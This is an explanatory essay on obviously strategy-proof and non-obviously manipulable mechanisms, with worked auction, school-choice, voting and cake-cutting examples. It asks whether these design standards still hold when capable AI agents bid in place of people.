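# Obviously strategy-proof and non-obviously manipulable mechanisms when the bidders are superhuman AI agents

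## What is a manipulation, and why would a designer care how hard it is to see?

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to write rules for people or firms who each know something the rule-maker does not. A *mechanism* is a set of rules that turns participants' reports or moves into an allocation and, where there is money, payments. For example, a sealed-bid auction turns bids into a winner and a price, and a city's school-assignment procedure uses families' rankings to assign children to public schools. Since the 1990s, economists have designed such rules for selling spectrum licences and for placing American medical graduates in their first jobs. *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (Li, 2024) sketches this history.

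Part of this work assumes that participants reason poorly. It produced two standards, obvious strategy-proofness (OSP) in 2017 and non-obvious manipulability (NOM) in 2020, both designed for human participants. AI agents can now bid in their place. In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) tested language models in auctions and school matching. For their main tests they chose models that still make mistakes, because more capable ones already play close to the optimal strategy and leave little to improve. A rule that works only because bidders overlook ways to manipulate it may stop working when AI bidders find them.

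### A bidder who values the item at 10

A participant's *type* is its private information, such as what an item is worth to it or how it ranks schools. Its *report* is what it tells the mechanism, which may differ from its type. A *manipulation* is a report that differs from the participant's type and gives it a better result than a truthful report would, for at least one set of reports by the others. A mechanism is *strategy-proof* (SP) if no manipulation exists, so that a truthful report is at least as good as any other, whatever the others report.

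Suppose a bidder values an item at 10 in an auction where the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. Bidding 10 can never earn this bidder anything, because winning would cost exactly what the item is worth to it. If the highest rival bid is 6, a bid of 7 wins and leaves a gain of 3. Bidding 7 is therefore a manipulation, and it is easy to see.

The sealed-bid *second-price auction* changes only the payment. The highest bidder still wins but pays the second-highest bid. Dealers sold stamps to collectors this way as early as 1893, and the economist William Vickrey reinvented the format in 1961. For the same bidder, 10 is now a *dominant* bid, meaning no other bid does better whatever the rivals do. The proof takes a few lines, and Blum and Sharma (2025) give a similar version in their course notes *Machine Learning for Algorithm Design*.

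Let p be the highest rival bid. If our bidder wins, it pays p and gains 10 − p; if it loses, it gains 0. Its own bid determines whether it wins, but not the price it pays.

- If p is below 10, winning is worth something, and a bid of 10 wins. Any other bid either wins too, at the same price p, or loses and gets 0.
- If p is above 10, winning costs more than the item is worth. A bid of 10 loses and gets 0. Any other bid either loses as well or wins at a loss.
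- If p is exactly 10, winning and losing are both worth 0.

No bid beats 10 in any of these cases, which completes the proof.

### The step at which people fail

The proof depends on its first three words, "Let p be", which hold the rivals' behaviour fixed while the bidder's own bid varies. This is *contingent reasoning*, the economists' term for comparing two actions case by case, with the others' behaviour fixed in each case. Here is how it works when our bidder compares an honest bid of 10 with a bid of 13.

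| Highest rival bid | Gain from bidding 10 | Gain from bidding 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 8 | 2 | 2 |
| 11 | 0 | −1 |
| 12 | 0 | −2 |
| 15 | 0 | 0 |

In every row of the table, a bid of 10 does at least as well as a bid of 13, and in some rows it does better. The higher bid wins more often, but all of the extra wins come at prices above 10. Someone who reads down the columns instead misses this and is tempted to overbid, because they see that a bid of 13 wins more often and might bring 6, while a bid of 10 might bring nothing.

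How much contingent reasoning a bidder needs depends on which bids it compares. Zhang (2026), in *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement*, gives the example of an auction with whole-dollar bids in which the item is worth $3.50 to the bidder and a tie for the highest bid means no sale. The dominant bid is $4. The bidder must check three separate cases to compare $4 with $7, but only one to compare it with $5.

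People often fail at this step. Niederle and Vespa (2023), in *Cognitive Limitations*, use the term "failure of contingent thinking" for someone who chooses well only when the presentation points to the cases that matter. In a committee-voting experiment they describe, about 15 per cent of participants cast the best vote. The share rose to 54 per cent when the instructions spelled out that a participant's vote would count only if the other two votes split. This added no facts, since participants already knew how the other two would vote and that the majority would decide. Even with this help, 46 per cent voted wrongly, so contingent reasoning cannot be the whole difficulty.

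Designers have practical reasons to worry about this. Li points out that many people take part in a school match or a large auction only once, so they can't learn from experience. Nor can the designer simply tell them that honesty is safe, because participants have reason to doubt it. The American medical match once made that claim about its procedure, and Google made it about its advertising auctions, and both were wrong, apparently by honest mistake. Manipulability is also unfair, since where lying helps, families who strategise well gain at the expense of those who don't. Concern about manipulation led Chicago to abandon a school-assignment mechanism in the middle of an admissions round in autumn 2009 and have thousands of applicants rank schools again under a new mechanism, which was manipulable too. Pathak and Sönmez (2013), in *School Admissions Reform in Chicago and England*, show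 that the old mechanism was at least as manipulable as any plausible alternative, including the replacement, so the change makes sense only if degrees of manipulability matter.

### The limited bidder

A designer needs a model of people who read down the columns, and *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Li, 2017) supplies one. A *limited bidder* knows the range of results each action can produce but cannot reason contingently. In a second-price auction, a limited bidder who values the item at 10 knows that bidding 10 leads to a gain between 0 and 10, and that bidding 13 leads to a result between −3 and 10. It cannot infer that if 13 would win at a price of 8, 10 would too.

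In a *third-price auction*, the highest bidder wins and pays the third-highest bid. As Li observes, the limited bidder cannot tell this auction from the second-price one, because in both, every sealed bid leads either to winning at a price no higher than the bid or to paying nothing. Yet the best way to play differs. Suppose our bidder values the item at 10 and faces two rivals who bid 11 and 4. Bidding 10 honestly loses, while bidding 12 wins at a price of 4, for a gain of 6. Overbidding is therefore a manipulation in the third-price auction, though it is never profitable in the second-price auction.

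### More than strategy-proofness, or less

A designer can respond to limited bidders in two opposite ways. One is to make honesty so plainly safe that even they can see it. The other is to tolerate profitable lies as long as limited bidders will not find them. *Non-Obvious Manipulability for Single-Parameter Agents and Bilateral Trade* (2022) describes the second as the more optimistic view, which seems fair.

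OSP is a demanding standard. It requires that, wherever a participant could first depart from the honest strategy, the worst possible result of staying honest is at least as good as the best possible result of departing. The second-price auction does not meet this standard, because an honest bid can yield 0 while a bid of 13 can yield as much as 10. An ascending auction, in which the price climbs until one bidder remains, does meet it, although it produces the same winner and price.

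*Obvious manipulations* (Troyan and Morrill, 2020) introduces NOM, the permissive answer. A mechanism is NOM if no lie has a better best case or a better worst case than the truth. The third-price auction is NOM because honesty brings 10 at best and 0 at worst, and no other bid improves on either figure. The gain of 6 from bidding 12 lies between these extremes, so the definition ignores it. NOM appeals to designers because it gives them more mechanisms to choose from. *Non-Obvious Manipulability of the Rank-Minimizing Mechanism* (Troyan, 2022) studies a rule that gives participants, on average, the highest-ranked places possible on their own lists. The rule is not SP, but it is NOM, and Troyan takes that as a reason to consider it for practical use.

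The three properties are ordered by strength. To see that OSP implies SP, suppose a mechanism is not SP, so that some lie does better than the truth for at least one set of reports by the others. At the point where the liar first departs from the honest strategy, one possible result of departing beats one possible result of honesty. The best result of departing must then beat the worst result of honesty, so the mechanism is not OSP. Li uses the same argument to prove something stronger, that in an OSP mechanism no group of participants can deviate together and all gain.

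SP implies NOM because, under SP, the truth does at least as well as the lie in every case. In the case where the truth does worst, the lie does no better, so the lie's worst result is no better than the truth's. In the case where the lie does best, the truth does at least as well, so the truth's best result is at least as good as the lie's.

The converse of each implication is false, which we can see by following the same bidder through four auctions. Troyan and Morrill define NOM for mechanisms that collect reports, so in the ascending auction the bidder's report is the price at which they plan to quit.

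| Auction | What the winner pays | OSP | SP | NOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascending | Price at which the last rival quits | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second-price | Highest rival bid | No | Yes | Yes |
| Third-price | Second-highest rival bid | No | No | Yes |
| Pay-as-bid | Own bid | No | No | No |

### The exact bidder, and what it knows

The *exact bidder* is the opposite extreme from the limited bidder. It computes without error the best report given its beliefs about the other bidders, and it reads along every row of the table of gains without effort. It is an idealisation, but a useful one for thinking about very capable AI agents.

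A bidder that reasons exactly may still lack information, though. The literature on NOM tends to mention limited reasoning and limited information together. *Non-obvious manipulability in division problems with general preferences* (2025), for instance, attributes missed manipulations to limited information about others' behaviour or to cognitive constraints. The standard example of a limited participant, which Troyan takes from the 2020 paper, also blurs the two. It is a group of parents who have tracked past school assignments but either do not understand the algorithm or have not been told what it is. A better reasoner can understand the algorithm once told, but it still needs data to work out one that nobody has disclosed.

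It matters which of three things an exact bidder knows, and the third-price auction shows clearly how they differ. Suppose our bidder values the item at 10 and faces two rivals whose bids are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 30. If it bids its true value, it gains 0.74 on average.

Suppose the bidder knows only the rules. It can work out what any bid would earn against any pair of rival bids, but it doesn't know which pair to expect. A bid of 20 earns 6 against rivals at 11 and 4, and loses 8 against rivals at 19 and 18. No bid is at least as good as the honest bid of 10 in every case and better in some. *Dominating Manipulations in Voting with Partial Information* (2011) uses the term "dominating manipulation" for the voting equivalent of such a bid, a dishonest vote that, given everything the voter knows, is never worse than the honest one and sometimes better. Such votes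 are harder to find when the voter knows less. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) gives the example of the Borda rule, which awards candidates points according to their place on each ballot. Under this rule, a voter with no information about the other ballots has no dominating manipulation.

A bidder that knows the rules and a distribution of the others' reports can calculate which bid has the highest expected gain. Our bidder might have estimated the even spread between 0 and 30 from past auctions. A bid of b (up to 30) beats both rivals with probability (b/30)², and when it does, the price averages b/3. The expected gain is therefore (b²/900) × (10 − b/3), which is largest at b = 20. The exact bidder bids twice what the item is worth to it. It will lose money in some auctions, but it gains 1.48 on average, double what it would gain by bidding honestly.

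If the bidder knows the actual reports, through a leak or a spy, it avoids even that risk. It outbids both rivals whenever the lower of their two bids is under 10 and otherwise does not try to win. Its average gain doubles again, to 2.96.

A participant can also have partial information. A voter, for example, might know only who is currently winning. How a lie looks to a participant can change as they learn more. *Singleton-Attainability and Transparent Access in Matching* (2026) separates manipulations that look attractive without information about the environment from those that become simple once a participant has it, and finds that the two do not coincide. One well-known matching procedure, in which the schools propose to the students, has no obvious manipulation but is simple to manipulate for a student who knows the environment.

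In the second-price auction, an exact bidder that knows only the rules does best by bidding 10. Its best bid is still 10 after it has read every rival's bid. A bidder with a dominant strategy gains nothing by spying on rivals, which Li counts among the main attractions of dominant-strategy mechanisms.

A limited bidder has no grounds for treating the second-price and third-price auctions differently, so a designer who expects only limited bidders might be content with either. An exact bidder with a record of past bids stays honest in the second-price auction but bids double its value in the third-price auction. This raises the question of which protections depend on the bidder being limited. Some may depend instead on missing information, on a market so large that one report hardly changes the result, or on dominance, and a stronger bidder tests each of these in a different way.

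## When is honesty obviously the best strategy?

Ascending and second-price auctions produce the same winner and price, but a limited bidder can see its best play only in the ascending auction. The difference must therefore lie in how the auction unfolds. Li's 2017 definition compares honesty with the alternatives only at particular moments in a game.

### The definition

A *strategy* is a plan that gives an action for every decision point the participant might reach. A decision point (game theorists call it an "information set") includes what the participant knows when its turn comes, such as the current price, but not facts hidden from it, such as how much rivals are willing to pay.

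Take the honest strategy S and some alternative S′. An *earliest point of departure* is a decision point where S and S′ choose different actions and which the participant could reach under either strategy. Participants remember their own moves, so up to that point the two strategies must have agreed. S is *obviously dominant* if, for every alternative S′ and at every earliest point of departure between them,

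best possible payoff from S′ ≤ worst possible payoff from S.

Both sides of the comparison cover everything the participant doesn't control: what the others have already done out of sight, what they will do next, and how any lottery turns out. A mechanism is OSP if honesty is obviously dominant for every participant, whatever that participant's type.

When a mechanism uses a lottery, a participant needs to know the odds to check ordinary dominance, which averages over chance. The odds don't matter for obvious dominance, because it counts a lucky draw as part of the best case, just as it does a weak rival.

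Golowich and Li (2021), in *On the Computational Properties of Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, compare the definitions of obvious strategy-proofness and plain strategy-proofness to show the difference. Let u(t, r) be a participant's payoff when it reports its true type t and the others report r, and let u(t′, r) be its payoff when it reports t′ instead.

- SP: u(t, r) ≥ u(t′, r) for every r.
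- OSP: u(t, r) ≥ u(t′, r′) for every r and every r′ still possible at a point where t and t′ lead to different actions.

The two inequalities differ only in the mark on the last r. SP compares telling the truth with lying against the same rivals. OSP requires the truth to do at least as well against the worst rivals as the lie does against the best ones, but only at the points where the two first lead to different actions.

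### Ten against eleven

The second-price auction failed this test when our bidder, who values the item at 10, considered bidding 13, and it fails even for a bid of 11. The two strategies diverge at the only decision point, the moment of bidding. A bid of 11 could win the item at a price of 0, a gain of 10, while a bid of 10 could lose, which leaves the bidder with 0.

Bidding 10 does not obviously dominate bidding 9 either, because a bid of 9 can also win at a price of zero. No bid in this auction is obviously dominant for our bidder.

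Li's rules for the ascending auction avoid trouble with ties. The auctioneer goes round the remaining bidders in a fixed order and asks each to raise its bid by a dollar or quit for good. The last bidder left wins and pays its latest bid. Our bidder's honest strategy is to agree to every price up to 10 and refuse 11.

| Price our bidder must accept or refuse | Honest action | Worst payoff from honesty | Departure | Best payoff from departing |
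|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stay | 0 | Quit | 0 |
| 6 | Stay | 0 | Quit | 0 |
| 9 | Stay | 0 | Quit | 0 |
| 11 | Quit | 0 | Stay | 0 |

The inequality holds at every price. At a price of 6, a bidder who quits gets 0. One who continues honestly either wins at a price between 6 and 10 or drops out later with 0, so it cannot end up below 0. At a price of 11, the honest move is to quit and get 0. A bidder who stays in takes a loss if it wins and gets 0 if a rival holds out longer.

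The strategies diverge at different points in the two auctions. In the sealed auction, a bidder chooses between 10 and 11 while a win at a price of 2 is still possible, and that possibility makes 11 look attractive. In the ascending auction, a bidder who plans to stop at 10 and one who plans to stop at 11 behave identically until the price reaches 11, and by then nobody can win at a low price.

### Games that a limited bidder cannot tell apart

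Li uses a theorem about the limited bidder to justify defining "obvious" by comparing a best case with a worst case, which may otherwise seem arbitrary.

His simplest example is a game in which Ann and Bob each choose left or right. Ann likes outcome A best, then B, then C, then D. The game has two versions.

| | Bob plays left | Bob plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1: Ann plays left | A | C |
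| Version 1: Ann plays right | B | D |
| Version 2: Ann plays left | A | C |
| Version 2: Ann plays right | D | B |

In version 1, left is dominant for Ann because it gives her A instead of B or C instead of D, depending on what Bob plays. In version 2, left is not dominant, because when Bob plays right it gives her C instead of B, and she prefers B. In both versions, left can lead to A or C and right can lead to B or D, so Ann cannot tell which game she is in if that is all she knows.

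Li calls two games *indistinguishable* for a participant if the participant's decision points and actions in one game can be paired with those in the other so that the same sequences of its own turns and actions are possible in both, and each sequence can lead to the same outcomes. The second-price and third-price auctions are indistinguishable to a bidder because the bidder has a single decision point in each, and any given bid can lead to the same results in both.

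The theorem is that a strategy is obviously dominant in a game exactly when it is dominant in every game the participant cannot distinguish from that game. The participant cannot distinguish the second-price auction from the third-price auction, where honest bidding is not dominant, so honest bidding cannot be obviously dominant in the second-price auction.

Li's proof starts from a decision point where the inequality fails, so the alternative's best payoff there exceeds honesty's worst. Li then builds a second game that begins with a hidden chance move. One branch repeats the original game, which keeps all the original outcomes possible. Chance always takes the other branch, where the alternative leads to its best case and honesty to its worst. For the second-price auction, this second game would be a rigged sale in which a bid of 10 loses and a bid of 11 wins for free. A limited bidder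 cannot tell the rigged sale from the real auction, and honesty is not dominant in the rigged sale.

For the converse, suppose honesty is not dominant in some indistinguishable game. Then some alternative strategy does better for some behaviour by the others. The two strategies diverge at one of the participant's own decision points, and both resulting outcomes are also possible from the matching point in the original game. At that matching point, one possible payoff from departing therefore exceeds one possible payoff from honesty, so the inequality fails.

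Mistaking a second-price auction for a third-price one can be expensive. According to *Approximating Auction Equilibria with Reinforcement Learning* (2024), when three bidders in a third-price auction have values spread evenly over a range starting at 0, the equilibrium is for each to bid twice its value. Suppose a bidder with a value of 10 makes this mistake and bids 20 against two honest rivals whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 15. It always wins, but it pays 10 on average and so gains nothing. An honest bid of 10 would have earned an average of 1.48.

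Li's limited bidder misunderstands the rules themselves, unlike the players in most behavioural theories of games. In models of "level-k" reasoning, for instance, players understand the rules but think only a few steps ahead about one another, and so misjudge what the others will do. This does no harm in a strategy-proof mechanism, because a dominant strategy is best against any behaviour. These theories therefore mostly predict perfect play in the second-price auction, but bidders in experiments do not play perfectly.

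Zhang and Levin (2017), in *Bounded Rationality and Robust Mechanism Design*, derive the same concept from a different model. They weaken the standard theory of choice under uncertainty to allow for people who cannot reason state by state. They show that a strategy is obviously dominant exactly when everyone whose preferences fit this weaker theory would choose it over any deviation. The definition looks less arbitrary because two different models of the same limitation lead to it.

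### Why sealed reports are not enough

Economists who study strategy-proof mechanisms usually ignore the order of moves, as the *revelation principle* allows. If a procedure has dominant strategies, the designer can instead ask everyone for a sealed report of their type and carry out each person's strategy for them. The result is the same, and honest reporting is dominant. Applying this to the ascending auction means asking each bidder in advance for the price at which it would quit. This produces the second-price auction, in which honesty is still dominant but no longer obviously dominant.

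Object allocation works the same way. Suppose four people divide four prizes in an order set by lottery. If they submit sealed rankings before they know the order, honesty isn't obviously dominant, because an honest ranking might bring someone their third choice, while a ranking with their second choice on top might bring the second. Honesty is obviously dominant if each person instead picks from the remaining prizes when their turn comes, since they can't do better than taking the one they like best. The two procedures give the same allocation when everyone is honest, but Li's laboratory subjects made far fewer mistakes when they picked in turn.

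A designer who wants an OSP mechanism must therefore search through possible sequences of moves, whose number grows exponentially with the number of types. Golowich and Li show that the search is still manageable. The designer loses no possibilities by considering only procedures in which participants take turns publicly answering questions about their type. A question is "obvious" if every result of a truthful answer is at least as good as every result of a lie.

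Suppose the designer wants the bidder with the highest value to win and pay the second-highest value. To keep honesty obviously the best strategy, the auctioneer has to start with low prices. If the auctioneer first asks a bidder whether the item is worth more than 1 to it, and a "no" means dropping out, honesty is obviously best, because a false "no" brings 0 and a truthful "yes" never brings less. If the auctioneer instead opens with "Is it worth more than 9?" and bidders who answer "no" stay in the running, honesty is no longer obviously best. A truthful "yes" might still end in a loss to a rival who values the item at 12, while a false "no" might lead to a win at a price of 2.

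Golowich and Li's algorithm repeatedly selects an obvious question. It never has to backtrack, because an obvious question stays obvious after other answers narrow the possibilities. If the obvious questions run out before everyone's type is known, no OSP mechanism exists for that rule. Given a complete table of payoffs, the running time grows more slowly than the square of the table's size. Checking for ordinary strategy-proofness takes time proportional to the table's size, so the extra burden on the designer is modest.

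### Personal-clock auctions

In many settings, each participant either wins or doesn't, as in bidding for an item or a contract. Each participant's type is a single number, its value for winning, and money can change hands. Economists have long known that SP in these yes-or-no allocations requires that a higher value never turn a winner into a loser. This essentially fixes the payments but leaves the auction format open. Li proves that OSP also determines much of the format, because every OSP mechanism is a *personal-clock auction* once the designer deletes branches that nobody would ever reach.

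In a personal-clock auction, each participant repeatedly chooses between a sure thing and a tentative alternative whose terms can only get worse. For a buyer, the sure thing is usually to leave with nothing, and the alternative is to buy at a rising price. Whenever the terms worsen, the participant must be able to quit. Prices can differ between participants, rise in jumps and depend on what others have done, and the auctioneer may force someone out. Conversely, honesty is obviously dominant in any personal-clock auction.

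The main step of the proof is by contradiction. Suppose that at some point a bidder who values the item at 6 might still win, a bidder who values it at 10 might still lose, and the two would act differently. Let p be a price at which the bidder who values it at 6 might win.

- For the bidder worth 6, honesty may lead to a gain of 6 − p, while imitating the other may lead to a loss of the auction, worth 0. Obvious dominance requires 6 − p ≥ 0, so p is at most 6.
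- For the bidder worth 10, honesty may lead to 0, while imitating the other may lead to a gain of 10 − p. Obvious dominance requires 0 ≥ 10 − p, so p is at least 10.

No price satisfies both conditions, so the two bidders must act the same way. While bidders with several different values could still win or lose, the auctioneer can separate out either only those who are now certain to lose or only those who are now certain to win. A rising price does this by removing the bidders with the lowest values first. A sealed-bid auction breaks the rule immediately, because bidders who value the item at 6 and 10 submit different bids while either could still win or lose.

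Li notes in his survey that the ascending auction is the only obviously strategy-proof format that gives the item to the bidder who values it most and charges only the winner.

Sellers can also bid in a clock auction. As part of a 2017 radio spectrum auction that raised $19.8 billion, the US Federal Communications Commission bought broadcasting rights back from television stations. It made each station an opening offer, then lowered it step by step. At any point, a station could quit and stay on the air, or continue and either sell its rights at the current price or receive a lower offer.

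To decide which offers to lower, the agency had to work out which of up to 3,000 stations could share a channel without interference, given 2.7 million potential conflicts. Most bidders couldn't check that calculation, but they didn't need to. Their best strategy was to quit once the offer fell below the value of staying on the air, however the algorithm set the offers. *Bayesian and Randomized Clock Auctions* (2022) makes the same point about clock auctions for buyers, where a bidder should stay in until the price exceeds its value, no matter how the auctioneer chooses the prices.

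### How far ahead must a participant look?

A strategy can be obviously dominant and still be very hard to find. Li points out that any multiple-choice mathematics quiz has an obviously dominant strategy, which is to tick the right answers. His definition also doesn't account for the effort of searching through a long game. Strong chess players often miss forced wins, even though the winning strategy is obviously dominant. Its worst case is a win, and no deviation can lead to anything better.

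*A Theory of Simplicity in Games and Mechanism Design* (Pycia and Troyan, 2023) gives an example closer to market design. Two players divide 100 objects, and the player who moves first may take object 1 or pass. Suppose this player likes object 100 best and object 1 second. Passing is obviously dominant, but after passing, the player may go through dozens of turns before it can take object 100 or return to object 1. To see that passing is safe, it would have to reason backwards from the end of the game.

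The obvious-dominance test assumes that participants can perfectly foresee their own future moves but not anyone else's. Pycia and Troyan limit this foresight with a *planning horizon*, the set of its own future turns that a participant plans for. At each turn, the participant forms a partial plan, which it may revise later. An action passes the test if the worst payoff from following the partial plan is at least as good as the best payoff from taking any other action at that turn. The worst case also includes anything the participant itself might do beyond its horizon.

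With an unlimited planning horizon, this standard is the same as OSP. Pycia and Troyan call a mechanism *one-step simple* if it meets the standard when participants can plan only one turn ahead, and *strongly obviously strategy-proof* if it meets the standard when they can't plan ahead at all. Shorter horizons make the standard stricter. Li's theorem extends to every horizon. A partial plan meets the standard exactly when it is dominant in every game that a participant with that horizon could mistake for the real one.

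Our bidder can play an ascending auction by planning one turn ahead. At a price of 4, it considers staying in now and quitting at 5. That plan either wins at 4, for a gain of 6, or gains nothing, while quitting now is certain to gain nothing, so it stays. At 5, it drops the plan to quit and reasons the same way about 6, continuing like this up to its value. It takes exactly the same actions as a bidder following the honest strategy, even though its plans contradict one another.

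If a bidder cannot plan its later decisions at all, the ascending auction no longer offers it an obviously best move. A bidder that values the item at 10 and stays in at 4 might gain 6, but it might also carry on to 15 and win at a loss of 5, so neither staying nor quitting is obviously better. The ascending auction is therefore not strongly obviously strategy-proof, but a posted price is. At a take-it-or-leave-it price of 7, buying brings 3, refusing brings 0, and there is no later move to worry about. Pycia and Troyan show that in every mechanism of this strictest kind, each participant in effect chooses once from a menu.

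*Are simple mechanisms optimal when agents are unsophisticated?* orders most of these standards by the skill that participants can do without. The order below adds the one-step standard.

| Standard | Participants need not | A way to sell one item that meets it |
|---|---|---|
| SP | predict what others will do | Second-price auction |
| OSP | reason contingently either | Ascending auction |
| One-step simple | plan more than one turn ahead either | Ascending auction |
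| Strongly obviously strategy-proof | plan ahead at all | Posted price |

The ascending auction appears twice because every personal-clock auction is one-step simple. So for yes-or-no allocations with money, a designer who already requires OSP loses nothing by also requiring one-step simplicity. In general, though, shorter planning horizons restrict which allocation rules a designer can use. For any limit on foresight, Pycia and Troyan find rules that a designer can carry out only if participants plan one more turn ahead.

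A mechanism that removes planning altogether may fail to give the item to the bidder who values it most. A seller who posts a price of 7 may sell to the first person who comes along, who values the item at 8, and have nothing left for a later bidder who values it at 10. No strongly obviously strategy-proof mechanism can reliably avoid this problem once there are two or more bidders with at least three possible values each. Many sellers seem willing to accept that. eBay began as an auction site, but most of its trade moved to posted prices during the 2000s. Pycia and Troyan offer simplicity as one explanation, though buyers may instead have preferred not to wait for an auction to end.

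## When is a lie obvious, and what remains when only obvious lies are ruled out?

OSP sets the worst result of honesty against the best result of a lie, which is why so few mechanisms meet it. The definition that Troyan and Morrill proposed in 2020 compares like with like. As before, u(t, r) is the payoff from the truth and u(t′, r) the payoff from a lie when the others report r. A mechanism is NOM if every lie t′ meets two conditions:

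- Best case: the highest u(t′, r) over all r ≤ the highest u(t, r) over all r.
- Worst case: the lowest u(t′, r) over all r ≤ the lowest u(t, r) over all r.

A lie that violates either condition is an *obvious manipulation*. The two sides of an inequality may involve different reports by the other bidders, since the reports that are best for a liar may not be the ones that are best for an honest bidder.

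If a lie breaks even one condition, it must sometimes give a better result than the truth. If the lie has the better best case, it beats the truth when the others make the reports that produce that case, because the truth can bring at most its own best case, which is lower. If the lie has the better worst case, it beats the truth when the others make the reports that give the truth its worst result, because the lie brings at least its own worst case, which is higher. Both arguments use only the range of results that each report can bring, so a limited bidder can follow them.

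Troyan and Morrill also proved the converse, that a limited bidder can be certain a lie sometimes benefits it only if the lie is obvious. Formally, a lie is an obvious manipulation exactly when it is a manipulation in every mechanism that the limited bidder could mistake for the real one. Doi, Ikeda and Nakamura (2026), in *Obvious Group Manipulations and Top Trading Cycles*, give a more general proof that drops the original assumption of at least three participants.

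Their proof takes a lie that meets both conditions and builds a lookalike mechanism in which it never pays. The lookalike keeps the range of results for each report but changes which reports by the others lead to which result. If the truth and the lie can both lead to a result, they now do so for the same reports by the others. When the lie leads to a result that the truth can't reach, the truth leads to its best result, and when the truth leads to a result that the lie can't reach, the lie leads to its worst. This requires the others to have enough possible reports to match the results in this way. For example, the second-price auction is a lookalike of the third-price auction, and overbidding can pay only in the third-price auction.

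Li's theorem has the same form. Honesty is obviously dominant when it is dominant in every lookalike, just as a lie is obvious when it is a manipulation in every lookalike. In many mechanisms, a limited bidder can see neither that honesty is safe nor that a lie would help. OSP rules out these mechanisms, while NOM allows them. A designer who relies on NOM is therefore assuming that a bidder in doubt will tell the truth.

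### A better best case and a better worst case

In a first-price auction, our bidder with a value of 10 gains nothing from an honest bid, whether it wins or loses. A bid of 7 earns 3 if it wins. The worst case is 0 for both bids, so the lie is obvious only because its best case is better than the honest bid's.

In the *Boston mechanism*, a common method of assigning school places, a lie can be obvious because it improves the worst case. Each school first considers only the children who ranked it first and admits them in order of priority, which might depend on where they live. Those places are final, and schools with places left then consider the children who ranked them second, and so on.

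Suppose three children apply to three schools with one place each. Maya prefers school A to B and B to C, and she has the highest priority at B. If she ranks the schools honestly, another child may take A while the third child, who ranked B first, takes B. Her priority at B can't help her once the place is filled, so she ends up at C. If she ranks B first, she is certain to get it.

| Report | Best case | Worst case |
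|---|---|---|
| First-price auction: honest bid of 10 | 0 | 0 |
| First-price auction: bid of 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Boston: A first (honest) | A | C |
| Boston: B first | B | B |

Maya's lie has a worse best case than the truth, but one broken condition is enough.

An obvious lie can still be foolish, because the definition covers lies that a participant can see would sometimes help, however rarely. In the first-price auction, a bid of 1 has a best case of 9, far better than that of a bid of 7, but it will hardly ever win. Maya's lie loses her a place at A whenever honesty would have got her one.

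### Mechanisms that pass

Under *deferred acceptance* (DA), one side proposes in order of preference and the other holds its best offers until no proposals remain. Because acceptances are provisional, Maya can safely propose to A first. If A rejects her, she proposes to B, which drops any child it was holding to make room for her. Her worst case is B whether or not she lies.

When children propose, DA is strategy-proof for them. When schools propose, a child can sometimes gain by lying, but the mechanism is still NOM. If families may list as few schools as they like, so is every *stable* mechanism, meaning one that never leaves a child and a school who would both prefer each other to what they got.

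- Best case: if no other child wants Maya's favourite school, any stable mechanism gives her a place there. No lie can improve on that.
- Worst case: let W be the worst school to which honesty can lead. When Maya ends up at W, every school she prefers is full of children with higher priority there. Now suppose each of those children had listed only the school that admitted them. They would keep their places whatever Maya reported, so no lie could be sure of getting her anything better than W.

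Troyan notes that the 2020 result also covers mechanisms that improve on a stable matching, giving every child a place at least as good as the stable one.

Auctions divide in a similar way. A *uniform-price auction* sells several identical units and charges winners the highest losing bid for each unit. A bidder who wants several units can gain by bidding low on some of them, since one of its own bids may set the price. The auction is still NOM, because no other bid has a better best case or worst case than honest bidding. If rivals bid nothing, an honest bidder gets every unit it wants for free, and if they bid high enough, it gets nothing and pays nothing. The pay-as-bid version, in which winners pay what they bid for each unit, fails to be NOM for the same reason as the first-price auction. So does any efficient, voluntary and unsubsidised mechanism for trade between one buyer and one seller.

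*Contractual Structure and Obvious Manipulation in Many-to-Many Matching* (Arribillaga, Millan and Pepa Risma, 2026) shows that the result for stable mechanisms has a limit, which comes from the terms of employment. In one example, restated here in terms of shifts, a hospital with a single post would most like to hire the first doctor for nights, then a second doctor, then the first doctor for days. The first doctor will work only days. If she reports this honestly and the second doctor wants the post, she gets nothing.

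Suppose she instead claims that she would also accept nights. The only stable result is then to hire her for nights, whatever the second doctor reports. A mechanism that searches for improvements for the doctors then moves her to days, because she prefers days and the hospital would accept the change. Her lie guarantees her the job she wants, so it is an obvious manipulation.

DA with hospitals proposing can also fail when a doctor and a hospital have several possible contracts. DA with doctors proposing passes as long as no doctor would sign two contracts with the same hospital. If each pair has at most one possible contract, as in school choice, Arribillaga and colleagues confirm that every stable mechanism passes, as does every mechanism that improves on a stable result.

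### Votes, cakes, water and teams

Voting was one of the first fields researchers extended the idea to. Aziz and Lam (2021), in *Obvious Manipulability of Voting Rules*, find that many rules are not obviously manipulable, including every rule that elects the candidate who would beat each of the others head to head whenever such a candidate exists. Some versions of *k-approval*, in which each voter gives one point to each of k candidates, are obviously manipulable.

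A committee of two shows how this can happen. Each member approves three of four candidates, and ties go to whichever comes first in the order C, B, A, D. One member prefers A to B, B to C and C to D, so the honest ballot leaves out D. If the other member leaves out C, then A and B tie and B wins. In every other case C wins. The honest voter therefore gets B at best and C at worst. If this voter lies by leaving out C instead of D, A wins when the other member leaves out B, and B wins otherwise, so the lie is better in both the best and the worst case.

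In a large electorate this kind of lie usually disappears, because the other voters can elect anyone however one voter votes. Every ballot that voter could cast then has the same best case and the same worst case.

One of NOM's clearest successes is in fair division. When people divide a cake whose parts they value differently, strategy-proofness conflicts with *proportionality*, the guarantee that each of n people gets at least 1/n of the cake by their own valuation. Ortega and Segal-Halevi (2019), in *Obvious Manipulations in Cake-Cutting*, extended the definition of NOM to procedures in which participants answer a series of questions, and found that it is compatible with proportionality. Not every proportional procedure is NOM, however. "I cut, you choose" fails because an honest cutter always gets exactly half by their own valuation, while one who cuts unevenly might get the larger piece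 and so has a better best case.

For a single divisible good such as irrigation water, the results depend on people's preferences. Suppose each farmer has an ideal amount and is worse off the further the allotment is from it. Arribillaga and Bonifacio (2023), in *Not obviously manipulable allotment rules*, observe that only the worst case then matters in checking whether an efficient rule is NOM, because an honest farmer's best case is always the ideal amount. Many efficient rules are NOM in this setting.

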